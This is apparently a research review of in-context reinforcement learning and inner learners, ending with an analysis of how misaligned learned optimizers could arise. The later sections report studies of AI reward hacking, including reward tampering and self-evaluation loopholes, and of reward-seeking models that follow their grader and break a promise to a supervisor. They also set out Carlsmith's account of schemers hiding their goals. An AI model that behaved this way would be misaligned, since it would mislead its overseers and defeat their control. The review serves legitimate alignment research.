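In a better test, GPT-4.1 mini wrote abstracts for 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers were published after its training data ended. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, while the model with rewards in its context reached 0.59 after 200 trials. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so the reward gave it new information. Some of the gain may have come from writing longer abstracts,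 because this measure doesn't penalize extra words.

Song and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-32B after randomly labelling earlier answers with a reward of 1 or 10. In 597 of 2,048 attention heads, the amount of attention an answer received correlated with its label, compared with about 100 expected by chance. With 500 observations per head, however, a head needs a correlation of only 0.09 to be counted. Like the temporal-difference signals in Llama, this is evidence that a model registers reward, but not that reward drives its improvement.

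*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) later built on the idea by replacing correct answers with a majority vote among the model's own answers to similar questions. Qwen2.5 7B's score on a mathematics competition rose from 7.9% to 18.8%, but the gain combines the effects of rewards, written feedback and a final vote.

### What happens when the rewards are wrong

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the role of reward directly. They used two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of automatic tests that a program passes. They also used ScienceWorld. Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each science task, with its earlier attempts in its context under one of four conditions:

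- true rewards
- flipped rewards, so that the best attempts carry the lowest scores
- random rewards
- no rewards

The flipped reward was

$$
r'=r_{\max}+r_{\min}-r
$$

so a program that passed 90% of its tests carried a score of 10%.

The model did better with memory than without it under all four conditions. Flipped rewards gave slightly lower scores than true ones on the programming problems, but the model still improved. Random rewards and no rewards gave nearly the same results as true rewards, even though the ScienceWorld prompt told the model to imitate high-scoring attempts and avoid repeating low-scoring ones. Kwon and colleagues repeated the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and got similar results.

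These results don't rule out a modest benefit from true rewards. On MBPP+, where scores run from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098).

In this experiment, the rewards could also affect which attempts the model made, and so what was later in its memory. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the memory held the same five attempts for each problem and only the rewards changed. They called an improvement reward-sensitive if the model scored higher than it did without memory, and higher with true rewards than with either random or flipped ones. Six models each tried 30 problems from each programming set.

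| Model | No improvement | Improved regardless of reward | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 of the 360 pairs of problem and model, or 3.9%, were reward-sensitive. The fairer figure is 14 of 147, or about 10%, because the 213 pairs without improvement are little help in finding what causes improvement. Even 10% may be too low, because ties count as improvement regardless of reward. If a model solves a problem under every condition, the test can't detect an effect of reward. Still, the models that improved on more problems were hardly more sensitive to reward.

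The reward-sensitive share was higher when memory built up over trials, reaching half of the improvements on MBPP+. But even if reward made no difference, true rewards would come first of the three conditions a third of the time, assuming no ties.

### How much the model copies

Kwon and colleagues also measured how strongly an attempt in memory makes the model produce it again. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten attempts at a programming problem, then removed one attempt, $\tau$, and calculated

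$$
\Delta(\tau)=\log\pi(\tau\mid q,\mathcal M)-\log\pi(\tau\mid q,\mathcal M\setminus\{\tau\})
$$

where $q$ is the problem, $\mathcal M$ is the memory and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to writing that attempt. The logarithms are averages per token, the small units of text that the model produces. They also sampled 500 new answers per condition and counted exact repeats, ignoring superficial differences in the code.

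| Reward shown | Δ, worst attempt | Δ, best attempt | Repeats of worst | Repeats of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory at all | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Flipped for this attempt | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the model the worst attempt without any rewards raised that attempt's log-probability by 0.416 per token, which multiplies the typical probability of each token by about 1.5. Adding the true rewards made the model less likely to copy the worst attempt and more likely to copy the best, as reinforcement learning would. Flipping the rewards had the opposite effect.

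The largest change from the condition without rewards was 0.058, when the worst attempt was given a high score. Dividing this by 0.416, the effect of showing the attempt, gives an estimate that reward has about 14% as much effect. Comparing true and flipped rewards for the same attempt instead gives a difference of 0.114, or 27%. For the best attempt, showing it raised the repeat rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding its true reward raised it by another 1.2. These repeat rates are small, and some differ by about a point between the paper's main text and its appendix, so I wouldn't put much weight on them. The 14% measures copying, and doesn't mean that reward accounts for 14% of the improvement.

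Other changes had larger effects. Moving the best attempt to the end of the memory made the model repeat it more often, 13.2% of the time instead of 3.0%. Telling the model to try something meaningfully different hardly reduced copying. About 30% of its answers still matched something in memory, compared with 16% when it had no memory. Replacing the raw attempts with written reflections lowered the share of matching answers to about 12%.

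On MBPP+, the model scored about the same when the attempts in its memory no longer made sense. It averaged 0.245 with intact attempts from an earlier run, 0.243 when Kwon and colleagues shuffled their lines, and 0.242 when they inserted errors that stopped the code from running. Attempts at a different problem lowered the score to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the attempts must concern the right task, but their ScienceWorld results support this only in part. There, the model scored −43.0 with attempts at another task and −32.5 with independent attempts at the same task, but only −42.2 with attempts at the same task from an earlier run with rewards.

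Kwon and colleagues interpret these results as ordinary in-context learning, in which a model picks up the form and subject matter of its examples. They compare them to an earlier finding that language models can learn from examples almost as well when the labels are random. On this reading, the models in these experiments are not following reward, though they may have other goals.

### Why the experiments disagree

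Reward seems to matter most when the model can't get the same information elsewhere. When category labels are meaningless, the model can learn which label is right only from feedback, just as it can learn which arm of a bandit is better only from reward. A programming problem includes a description of what the program should do, so a model may be able to judge its earlier attempts without a score. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that judged its attempts carefully should do worse when they are scrambled.

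The form of the reward also matters. Monea and colleagues gave feedback in words. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the rewards hurt performance noticeably more than it had with numbers. They also found that filling the memory with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than filling it with the lowest-scoring ones. As in the experiments with deleted failures, a program that uses reward to select attempts can improve results even if the model reading the memory doesn't use the reward itself.

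Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models, none of which they knew to have more than 100 billion weights, so the strongest current models may behave differently. The copying measurements come from one model. The researchers also focused on raw histories and did not train any model to learn from reward in its context.

### Training language models to adapt

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the RL² recipe to Qwen3-4B. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three trials at a task and stops at the first success. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which goes into its context along with the failed attempt. Outer training maximizes

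$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{n=0}^{2}\gamma_{\text{trial}}^{\,n}\sum_t\gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t}\,r_t^{(n)}\right]
$$

where $r_t^{(n)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of trial $n$, counting from zero. With $\gamma_{\text{trial}}=0.6$, a success on the second trial is worth 60% of a success on the first, and a success on the third is worth 36%. A failed first trial can therefore still be worthwhile if it makes a later success likely enough.

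The comparison model trained with GiGPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language agents. It trained on the same number of attempts, but each attempt was independent. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three trials. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Independent attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
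| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | Independent attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | Independent attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper, the LaMer agent solved on its second trial 40% of the games it had failed on its first, compared with 6% for the other agent. It did worse on the first trial but better on the training objective, scoring 0.60 per game to the other agent's 0.54 when the discount within trials is ignored.

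The LaMer agent also did better on new tasks in a familiar setting. After training on four kinds of household task in a text-based house, it succeeded on 81% of tasks that involved cooling an object, which was not one of the four, against 58% for an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Whether LaMer increased exploration depends on whether it is compared with the untrained model or with ordinary reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues found that the untrained model's attempts varied most. Ordinary reinforcement learning removed much of that variety, and LaMer kept more of it. Variety is only a rough measure of exploration, because an agent can try many different things without learning anything useful. The better results in second trials are stronger evidence that the agent uses what happened in the first.

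Reflections seem to be the most useful part of the memory. The agent solved 80.5% of Minesweeper games within three trials when its memory held only reflections, 69.5% when it held only raw attempts, and 74.4% when it held both. This fits the finding that raw attempts, unlike reflections, encourage copying.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed the objective so that each trial earns the improvement over the one before. Over three trials, with $R_0=0$, the rewards add up to

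$$
(R_1-R_0)+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3
$$

so the undiscounted total depends only on the last trial, and the agent can use the first two to gather information. In practice, Yang and colleagues discount later trials, which leaves some weight on the first.

They also trained the agent on tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker against opponents with different fixed strategies. The opponent's strategy is hidden, so the agent has to work it out from earlier games. In tic-tac-toe, the agent succeeded in 67.2% of final trials, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for training on independent attempts. It also drew every game against an opponent it had not trained on, but perfect play in tic-tac-toe always gets at least a draw, so this doesn't require learning about the opponent.

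In Yang and colleagues' comparison, LaMer did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and WebShop (70.3% against 79.7%), the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found. The advantage of training across trials evidently depends on the details of the setup. One difference is that Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues turned this off.

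We can't tell from success rates whether this training makes a model more sensitive to reward. LaMer's training may not, because an episode ends at the first success, so every earlier attempt in the agent's memory is a failure. Unless failed attempts earn different amounts of partial reward, the agent gets no practice at telling well-rewarded attempts from poorly rewarded ones, and may just learn to correct whatever it did last. MAGE's agent carries only written reflections from one trial to the next, so reward can affect later trials only through those reflections. A direct test would give both agents true, flipped and random rewards on tasks where nothing else in the context reveals which attempts succeeded.

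## How much can the inner learner do compared with its training?

The risk from an inner learner depends on how much it can learn as well as on what it pursues. If it only fills in a few details that outer training left open, tests before release should reveal most of what the agent can do. But if it can acquire substantial new abilities while it runs, an agent that looks harmless at the start of an episode may be harmful by the end.

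### Minutes of learning after centuries of training

The argument that inner learning is weak starts from how little experience it uses. AdA stopped improving after about 13 trials, and its longest trials had 300 steps, so its inner learning used at most 3,900 steps. Outer training used 100 billion. The ratio is

$$
\frac{10^{11}}{13\times300}\approx 2.6\times10^{7}
$$

or about 26 million steps of outer training for each step of inner learning. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the world runs at 30 frames per second and the agent acts on every fourth frame. At that speed, 3,900 steps take less than nine minutes, while 100 billion would take about 420 years.

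The ratio compares amounts of experience, not results. In those few minutes, AdA's success rate on new tasks nearly doubled. Starting from random weights, the outer algorithm would barely have begun learning to pick up objects in that time. Inner learning is much faster per step, but only because so much training came before it.

Another way to compare them is to count how much the agent has to find out. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A 9-by-9 Dark Room has 81 possible goals, so identifying the goal takes

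$$
\log_2 81\approx6.3\text{ bits}
$$

The same calculation gives the following figures for other tasks, treating all possibilities as equally likely.

| Task | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit in which one of two arms always pays | 2 | 1 |
| Dark Room | 81 | 6.3 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 6,561 | 12.7 |
| A task from AdA's training pool | 25 billion | 34.5 |

The AdA figure overstates what AdA has to discover, because its inputs already include the goal and any visible rules. Even if all 10⁴⁰ tasks that XLand allows were equally likely, identifying one would take only about 133 bits. Outer training could store far more information in AdA's 353 million weights.

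These numbers support Sam Marks's doubts about Dark Room, but they don't show that inner learning has to be weak. They measure how much information the agent must find, not how hard that information is to discover or use. The rules of chess fit on a page, but playing well takes a great deal of computation. An agent that read the rules of an unfamiliar game and then played it expertly would have received little information and done a lot with it. The tasks in these experiments required little learning, so they can't show how much a network could do if a task required more.

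### Memory, computation and training

AdA's memory covers at most the last 1,800 steps. If every trial runs to the maximum length, the first six are out of reach by the start of the 13th and can influence AdA only through what it has done since. AdA can't keep accumulating knowledge as weights can over months of training.

DeepMind's team extended the memory without storing more steps. A recurrent network processed the whole history, and the transformer attended only to a sample of the resulting steps, which covered four times as many trials. The recurrent network was meant to summarize the steps the transformer skipped. Agents with this memory and longer training episodes kept improving for longer, so the 13-trial limit was specific to one design and training schedule.

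The inner learner's computation per step is also limited. AdA uses the same six transformer layers before every action, however surprising the last result was. Gradient descent, by contrast, can go over the same experience many times. The transformers that ran temporal-difference learning could make only one update per layer before answering. Generating intermediate steps allows more updates, though in Xie and colleagues' network extra steps eventually stop helping.

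The range of training tasks may be the hardest limit to remove. A longer memory helps only if the network has learned to use what is in it, and outer training teaches that only where using the memory earned reward or improved the network's predictions. The tests on unfamiliar tasks show some learning beyond the training family, but much less than within it.

### Speed on familiar tasks and breadth

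Gwern Branwen's explanation of why an inner learner is fast also explains why it may be narrow. OpenAI's robot-hand network needs far less experience than the algorithm that trained it, but only on problems with robot hands. Which of the two is more powerful therefore depends on whether power means speed on familiar tasks or the range of tasks it can learn.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen illustrates the same trade-off with two human-designed algorithms. PILCO, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan, can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as ten attempts, while standard deep reinforcement learning may struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation to run on problems much more complex than this one.

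A learned rule can be fast simply because training has already settled most of what the agent would otherwise have to learn. Branwen describes a T-shaped maze where the reward occasionally moves between the left and right arms. A network could do well by counting recent failures and switching arms after a fixed number of them.

The number of failures that should make an agent switch arms depends on the maze. Suppose the reward moves with probability 0.05 before each trial, the correct arm pays 80% of the time and the other arm never pays. After a success, two failures in a row make it more likely than not that the reward has moved. If the correct arm pays only half the time, it takes four failures in a row. A network trained only on the 80% maze could have a rule of switching after two failures built into its weights. In the 50% maze, it would often abandon the correct arm, since two trials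 on that arm both fail by chance one time in four. A learner that also estimated how often the correct arm pays would cope with both mazes, but it would need extra evidence to make that estimate.

The price of breadth in evidence can be surprisingly low, however. Suppose one learner predicts well on familiar tasks and another on everything else, and a third averages their predictions. If $P_F$ and $P_O$ are the probabilities that the familiar-task learner and the other learner give to everything observed in an episode, $x$, then

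$$
-\log_2\left(\tfrac12P_F(x)+\tfrac12P_O(x)\right)\le 1-\log_2P_F(x)
$$

On a familiar task, the combined learner is worse than the specialist by at most one bit over the whole episode, however long it lasts. An agent that chooses actions may lose more, because it may have to use trials to find out which kind of task it faces, and some mistakes can't be undone. Still, the inequality suggests that a shortage of evidence doesn't force a fast learner to be narrow. The network capacity and variety of training needed to produce the broader learner are likely to be bigger constraints. In the regression and image experiments described earlier, networks needed thousands of training tasks before they learned broadly.

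Outer training also has the advantage that real results can correct it. Branwen describes a DeepMind project in which 30 agents learned to play capture the flag in teams. Within matches, each agent learned quickly from its own internal rewards for events such as scoring points. Between matches, a slower process replaced agents that won less with altered copies of agents that won more, and the alterations included changes to the internal rewards. If an agent's internal rewards led it to play in a way that scored points but lost matches, the slower process could eventually remove those rewards. An in-context learner with frozen weights gets no such correction while it runs.

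### Longer memories and written notes

People who expect inner learning to become stronger can point to AdA, which improved with larger models and longer memories. Inner learning could also become stronger in agents based on language models, because they can write notes to a file and read them later. These notes can hold conclusions as well as raw records, and they allow learning to outlast a single context window.

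Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), gives a useful account of what else such a system would need. He argues that open-ended progress has three ingredients:

- generating new ideas or variations
- selecting the ones that work
- accumulating them, so that later ideas build on earlier successes

Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They learn more because they can judge whether an idea makes sense, and that judgement improves with practice. The game-playing program AlphaZero also improved without outside data, but it relied on a built-in simulator that always identified the winner correctly.

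AdA has all three ingredients on a small scale. It tries combinations of objects, sees which work and builds on them in later trials, but it loses everything at the end of the episode. Language models are good at generating ideas but may be worse at selecting among them, since most of the in-context improvement in Kwon and colleagues' experiments did not depend on whether the rewards were right. If a model can't distinguish its good conclusions from its bad ones, longer notes will also preserve its mistakes.

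Byrnes judged that the public models of January 2025 did not have the full combination to any significant degree, because they could accumulate what they worked out only in a context window, which he thought far more limited than changing weights. He said this might soon be out of date, and part of it now is. He noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture without human help, but AI systems have since proved several. We can't tell from a proof alone how much of the work came from ability already in the weights and how much from learning along the way, so these successes don't show how strong inner learning has become.

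### A learning rule that transfers

The best evidence that a learned learning method can be broad comes from Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They used one neural network, the meta-network, as the reinforcement learning algorithm for a population of other networks, the agents. The search repeated three steps:

1. The agents played Atari video games and learned under the meta-network's current rule.
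2. The researchers' method estimated how a small change to the rule would have improved the agents' learning.
3. It changed the meta-network accordingly.

The resulting rule outperformed several human-designed algorithms, both on the games used in the search and on some environments that were not. It improved as the researchers added computation and more varied environments. The rule also trained agents to make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified in advance. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions signalled important events some time before they happened, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices would be.

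This counts against the idea that a learned learner must be narrow. But the rule changes the agents' weights, so it is a new method of outer training, not an inner learner running in a frozen network. That difference may help explain why the rule transfers. It only has to specify how to learn, because each agent can store what it learns about a new game in its own weights, whereas the robot-hand network has to keep both its way of adapting and its knowledge of hands in the same fixed weights.

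The researchers also deliberately searched for a learning rule. They chose the space of possible rules, and the search moved through it in small steps, so it could not have produced a radically different kind of reinforcement learning. Their result therefore gives little support to the claim that broad learners will appear by accident during ordinary training.

### The comparison with evolution

Humans are the usual example of an inner learner that overtook the process that made it. Natural selection changes genes slowly, but it produced brains that learn within a lifetime. People then went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with little change to their genes. Some writers expect AI to take a similar "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it aligned stop working.

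Quintin Pope argues against this comparison in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. Natural selection then makes a single small adjustment, and nearly everything the generation learned is lost when its members die. Human culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

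On this account, the leap happened because people began to keep some of the enormous amount of learning that had been going to waste, not because brains suddenly became much better at learning. AI training has no comparable waste, because gradient descent stores what the network learns in its weights as training proceeds, and developers spend most of their computation on one large network rather than millions of short-lived ones.

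AdA fits Pope's argument. Its training episodes lasted at most 1,800 steps. If we count each step as one update, a human generation has nearly 700,000 times as many updates as one episode. Pope also cites a meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers found they could remove almost all of the inner computation and get about the same performance.

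| | Outer process | What the faster learner changes | How long the learning lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdA | Reinforcement learning | Activations | One episode |
| Agent trained with the discovered rule | Search over learning rules | Its weights | As long as someone keeps the weights |
| Person | Natural selection | Connections between neurons | A lifetime, and partly beyond it through culture |

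Pope says that repeating the human case would require developers to deliberately create an inner learner, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Critics reply that an inner learner could be dangerous without any of these conditions. They argue that one could appear unintentionally and would only need to be better than the outer process at the things that matter. Pope offers the conditions only as requirements for repeating what happened in human evolution, so the objection would be fair only if they were meant to cover every way an inner learner could become dangerous.

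Another objection is that culture may not explain the whole leap. Many animals pass on more than genes, such as by teaching their young or leaving them an altered environment, as beavers do with dams. If so many species can avoid losing what they learn, it is odd that such a large gain was still available when humans appeared. Pope's side can answer that these channels carry very little compared with language. Byrnes objects that Pope focuses on passing on ideas and neglects selecting and accumulating them. An AI that gained those abilities could make a sudden leap even if it had long been able to absorb everything people write.

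Very long chains of reasoning also weaken Pope's contrast, because a language model that works on a hard problem for days does a great deal of reasoning between updates to its weights. This still only partly resembles a human lifetime. The model starts with what earlier training taught it, and developers can train it on the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection can't act directly on an animal's thoughts.

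Pope concludes that the human leap is no evidence for a similar leap in AI. The logic is the same as in Shah's argument about bandits. If the loss of learning at death would have led to the leap anyway, the leap is not evidence for the theory that inner learners generally overtake the process that trained them. But this conclusion is too strong if culture only probably explains the leap, because the human case is then still some evidence for the theory, though weaker than it first appears.

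Human evolution shows that a slow outer process can build a strong inner learner. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion connections, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning during life. Gradient descent is a much more efficient outer process than natural selection, which could help it build better inner learners. But it could also leave them less to learn, because it can put so much knowledge directly into the weights.

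### Measuring when inner learning overtakes outer training

The most direct measurement would give both processes the same experience. Researchers would take two copies of a trained network and a task unlike those in its training. One copy would keep its weights frozen and learn from its context, while the other would continue outer training on the new task. If $S_c(n)$ and $S_w(n)$ are their scores after $n$ steps, the quantity of interest is

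$$
n^*=\min\{\,n: S_w(n)>S_c(n)\,\}
$$

which is the point at which changing the weights becomes the better way to learn.

Earlier experiments suggest that inner learning already beats outer training over short periods on familiar kinds of task. Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned faster than the algorithm it imitated, but that algorithm reached slightly higher final scores, so the two curves crossed. In Kirsch and colleagues' image tasks, a frozen transformer was still ahead of gradient descent after 99 examples. Inner learning would be overtaking outer training if $n^*$ kept rising from one generation of models to the next, including on tasks far from the training family. If $n^*$ stayed close to the length of the training episodes, inner learning would still be a supplement to what the weights provide.

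The comparison has to give both learners the same amount of computation as well as the same experience, because a model that reasons for an hour after each step has an advantage over one that makes a single update. Researchers would also need to clear the frozen copy's memory at the end and test it again. Any improvement that remained would have come from something other than that memory, such as a change in the test.

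Whether inner learning can accumulate needs a separate test. An agent could work through 100 varied tasks and keep notes, then attempt a new task alongside a copy whose weights developers had updated on the same 100 tasks. If the agent with notes did better, inner learning would have produced something more useful than outer training did from the same experience. Researchers could then give the notes to a fresh copy of the model, let it extend them on further tasks, and pass them on again. Human culture grew through similar handovers. If performance kept rising over many handovers while the weights stayed fixed, inner learning would be accumulating despite the reset that now ends each episode.

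## From an inner learner to a misaligned goal: the argument step by step

A network that learns while its weights are frozen is not dangerous just because it learns. To get from such a network to the worry about misaligned learned optimizers takes five premises:

1. Ordinary training of capable agents produces inner learners.
2. These learners have an objective.
3. The objective can differ from the base objective, which is what outer training selects for.
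4. The objective reaches beyond the episode.
5. The learner is strong enough for the difference to matter.

An agent can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. RL², for example, learns within an episode, but nobody has shown that it has any goal that extends beyond the episode.

### Does ordinary training meet the conditions?

The agents in this literature had a memory that lasted across trials, a series of related tasks, and reward among their inputs. Standard reinforcement learning for language agents leaves out that memory. The model attempts the same task many times, but each attempt starts with an empty context, and training strengthens whatever the better attempts did. Jiang and colleagues had to add the link between attempts, and to their knowledge nobody had trained a language agent by meta-reinforcement learning before.

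Their tests before training suggest that a small model doesn't already have the ability. Qwen3-4B solved 12.9% of Sokoban puzzles within three plain attempts and 12.1% when it wrote a reflection on each failure before trying again. In Minesweeper the figures were 8.6% and 9.8%, so reflecting made almost no difference in either game.

Other groups have also built the ability in deliberately. *Meta-TTL* (2026) lists several projects that use reinforcement learning to train self-improvement. In its own method, the outer loop improves the written instructions that tell a model how to turn its last attempt into advice for the next. These deliberate efforts don't fit Botvinick's "You can't stop it" very well.

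However, the division into separate attempts is partly arbitrary. A coding agent may run its program, read the error message and fix the code twenty times before it submits its work. Its context holds all twenty tries, and the final reward depends on them. The agent may never see that reward, but the test results give it much the same information, and Wang and colleagues pointed out that the input doesn't have to be reward itself. Ordinary training on long tasks can therefore favour inner learning within one attempt, even if it does nothing to carry that learning over to the next. The premise is more plausible for agents that work for hours than for agents that make one short attempt at a puzzle.

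### Why the inner objective might be close to reward

There is little evidence that these learners have an objective at all, because researchers have not found a learner that learned to search over plans from reward alone, and behaviour rarely shows whether an objective is present. If an RL² agent does have an objective, the obvious candidate is the total reward it observes until the episode ends, since that is almost exactly what its training selects for.

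This makes in-context reinforcement learning an awkward example of inner misalignment. Unlike the Procgen agents, whose inputs never included reward, an in-context learner can detect when pursuing its goal no longer brings reward, provided the source of reward varied enough during training.

A proxy goal could still arise where reward comes late, as Demski suggested. For example, a maze might give reward only at the exit but turn on a light whenever the agent opens a useful door. Training favours using the light, because it lets the agent improve before it reaches the exit. Training doesn't particularly favour making the light a goal, since an agent that treats the light as a sign of later reward would do equally well. The two agents would behave differently only if the light stopped predicting the exit and the second agent had learned in training that this could happen.

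*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) classifies the models that training could produce by their goals. Its example is a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. The table adds two tests. In the first, gold cupcakes are easier to get than coins but earn no reward. In the second, developers honestly offer the model control of its own reward.

| What the model wants | Easy gold cupcakes | Control of its own reward |
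|---|---|---|
| Gold coins | Collects coins | Goes on collecting coins |
| Anything gold | Takes the cupcakes | Goes on collecting gold things |
| Reward on the episode | Collects coins | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Power later, with high scores as a means to it | Collects coins | May decline, to avoid exposing itself |

Carlsmith calls the last kind of model a schemer. Varied meta-training with reward as an input mainly selects against the model that wants anything gold, because that model keeps taking gold cupcakes while its reward stays at zero.

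If the result is a model that pursues reward, the remaining gap is between the reward and what the designers intended it to measure. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four environments with loopholes, including one that allowed tampering with the reward and one that had the model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This behaviour may have been bad, but training rewarded it, so it can be explained without a difference between the inner objective and the base objective. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of outer alignment.

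### Models that follow the grader

Recent work has tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if it forms a view of its grader (the program or model that scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, the user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data shows a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

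Models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. They made two copies of each model. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

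$$
\text{grader gap}=p_1-p_2
$$

where $p_1$ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions instead of ordinary loops, and $p_2$ is how often the second copy does. Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is then 50 points. A model that simply liked comprehensions would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the other authority would have a negative gap.

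Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

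The measure also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. That version had a gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made one model more responsive to its grader, and the evidence doesn't depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, stresses that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them. But the definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both a model that values reward and one that pursues reward to protect some other aim.

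The result is also not an example of in-context reinforcement learning, because the beliefs came from changes to the weights. Kwon and colleagues found that scores listed in the context made little difference to how language models improved. The two findings would be compatible even if both studies had used the same models, because a model may try to produce what its grader wants and still be bad at working out what that is from a list of scores.

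### Giving up reward now for more later

One forum reader called algorithm distillation a proof of concept for a powerful learned optimizer, but didn't think the paper was evidence for the usual worry, which is about a system that gives up reward in early attempts to gain more in later ones. The transformer does give up some early reward by exploring, but it learned to explore by copying algorithms that did.

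Agents trained on reward sometimes do give up immediate reward to get more later. On the eleven-armed bandit, the DeepMind network first pulled a low-reward arm because it revealed the best one. But Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, show how easily training can fail to produce this behavior. In one of their bandits, the first arm always gives more reward than the average arm but less than the best. Early in training, an agent that happens to find the best arm doesn't reliably go back to it, so trying other arms lowers its total reward. Training therefore teaches it to stay with the first arm before it has learned to use what it finds.

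RL² scored 56.1 on this bandit, less than half of Thompson sampling's 123.3. Norman and Clune's method scored 127.7 by training one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combining them only afterwards. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA has the same weakness as RL², since its designers found that it always maximized reward in the current trial.

Even a successful sacrifice of this kind would not show that an agent cares about anything beyond the episode. Carlsmith separates what people happen to call an episode from the period over which training actually pushes a model to care about results. Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is one trial in a ten-day RL² episode, the totals are:

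| Policy | Total over ten days |
|---|---|
| Take every day | 10 |
| Give every day | 90 |
| Give for nine days, then take | 91 |

The best RL² agent gives for nine days and takes on the tenth. This looks far-sighted, but the agent cares only about reward within the ten days that its training objective counts. An agent that also cared about day eleven would give on the tenth day and lose one point, so training would weakly discourage caring about day eleven.

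In most meta-training, the task changes and the agent's memory is cleared after each episode, so nothing the agent does can affect the next one. An agent that cared about later episodes would therefore earn the same reward as one that didn't, unless thinking about them made it worse at the current task. This kind of training gives no direct reason to expect longer-term aims, but it wouldn't reliably remove them either.

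The episode boundary can also be less secure than it looks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tested a dilemma of this sort on simple agents that were meant to care only about the present step. According to Carlsmith, agents trained with ordinary policy-gradient methods learned to take. Some Q-learning agents, however, learned to give almost 90% of the time, and adding an outer process that selected among whole agents also favoured giving. Designers therefore have to look at how the training works to know whether what they call an episode really is one.

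### Reward on the episode, or power afterwards

A schemer scores well in training as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith says this requires the model to understand that it is in training, to have a goal that extends beyond the episode, and to judge that scoring well is a good way to serve that goal. As far as anyone knows, a recurrent network with 48 units that plays bandit tasks meets none of these requirements.

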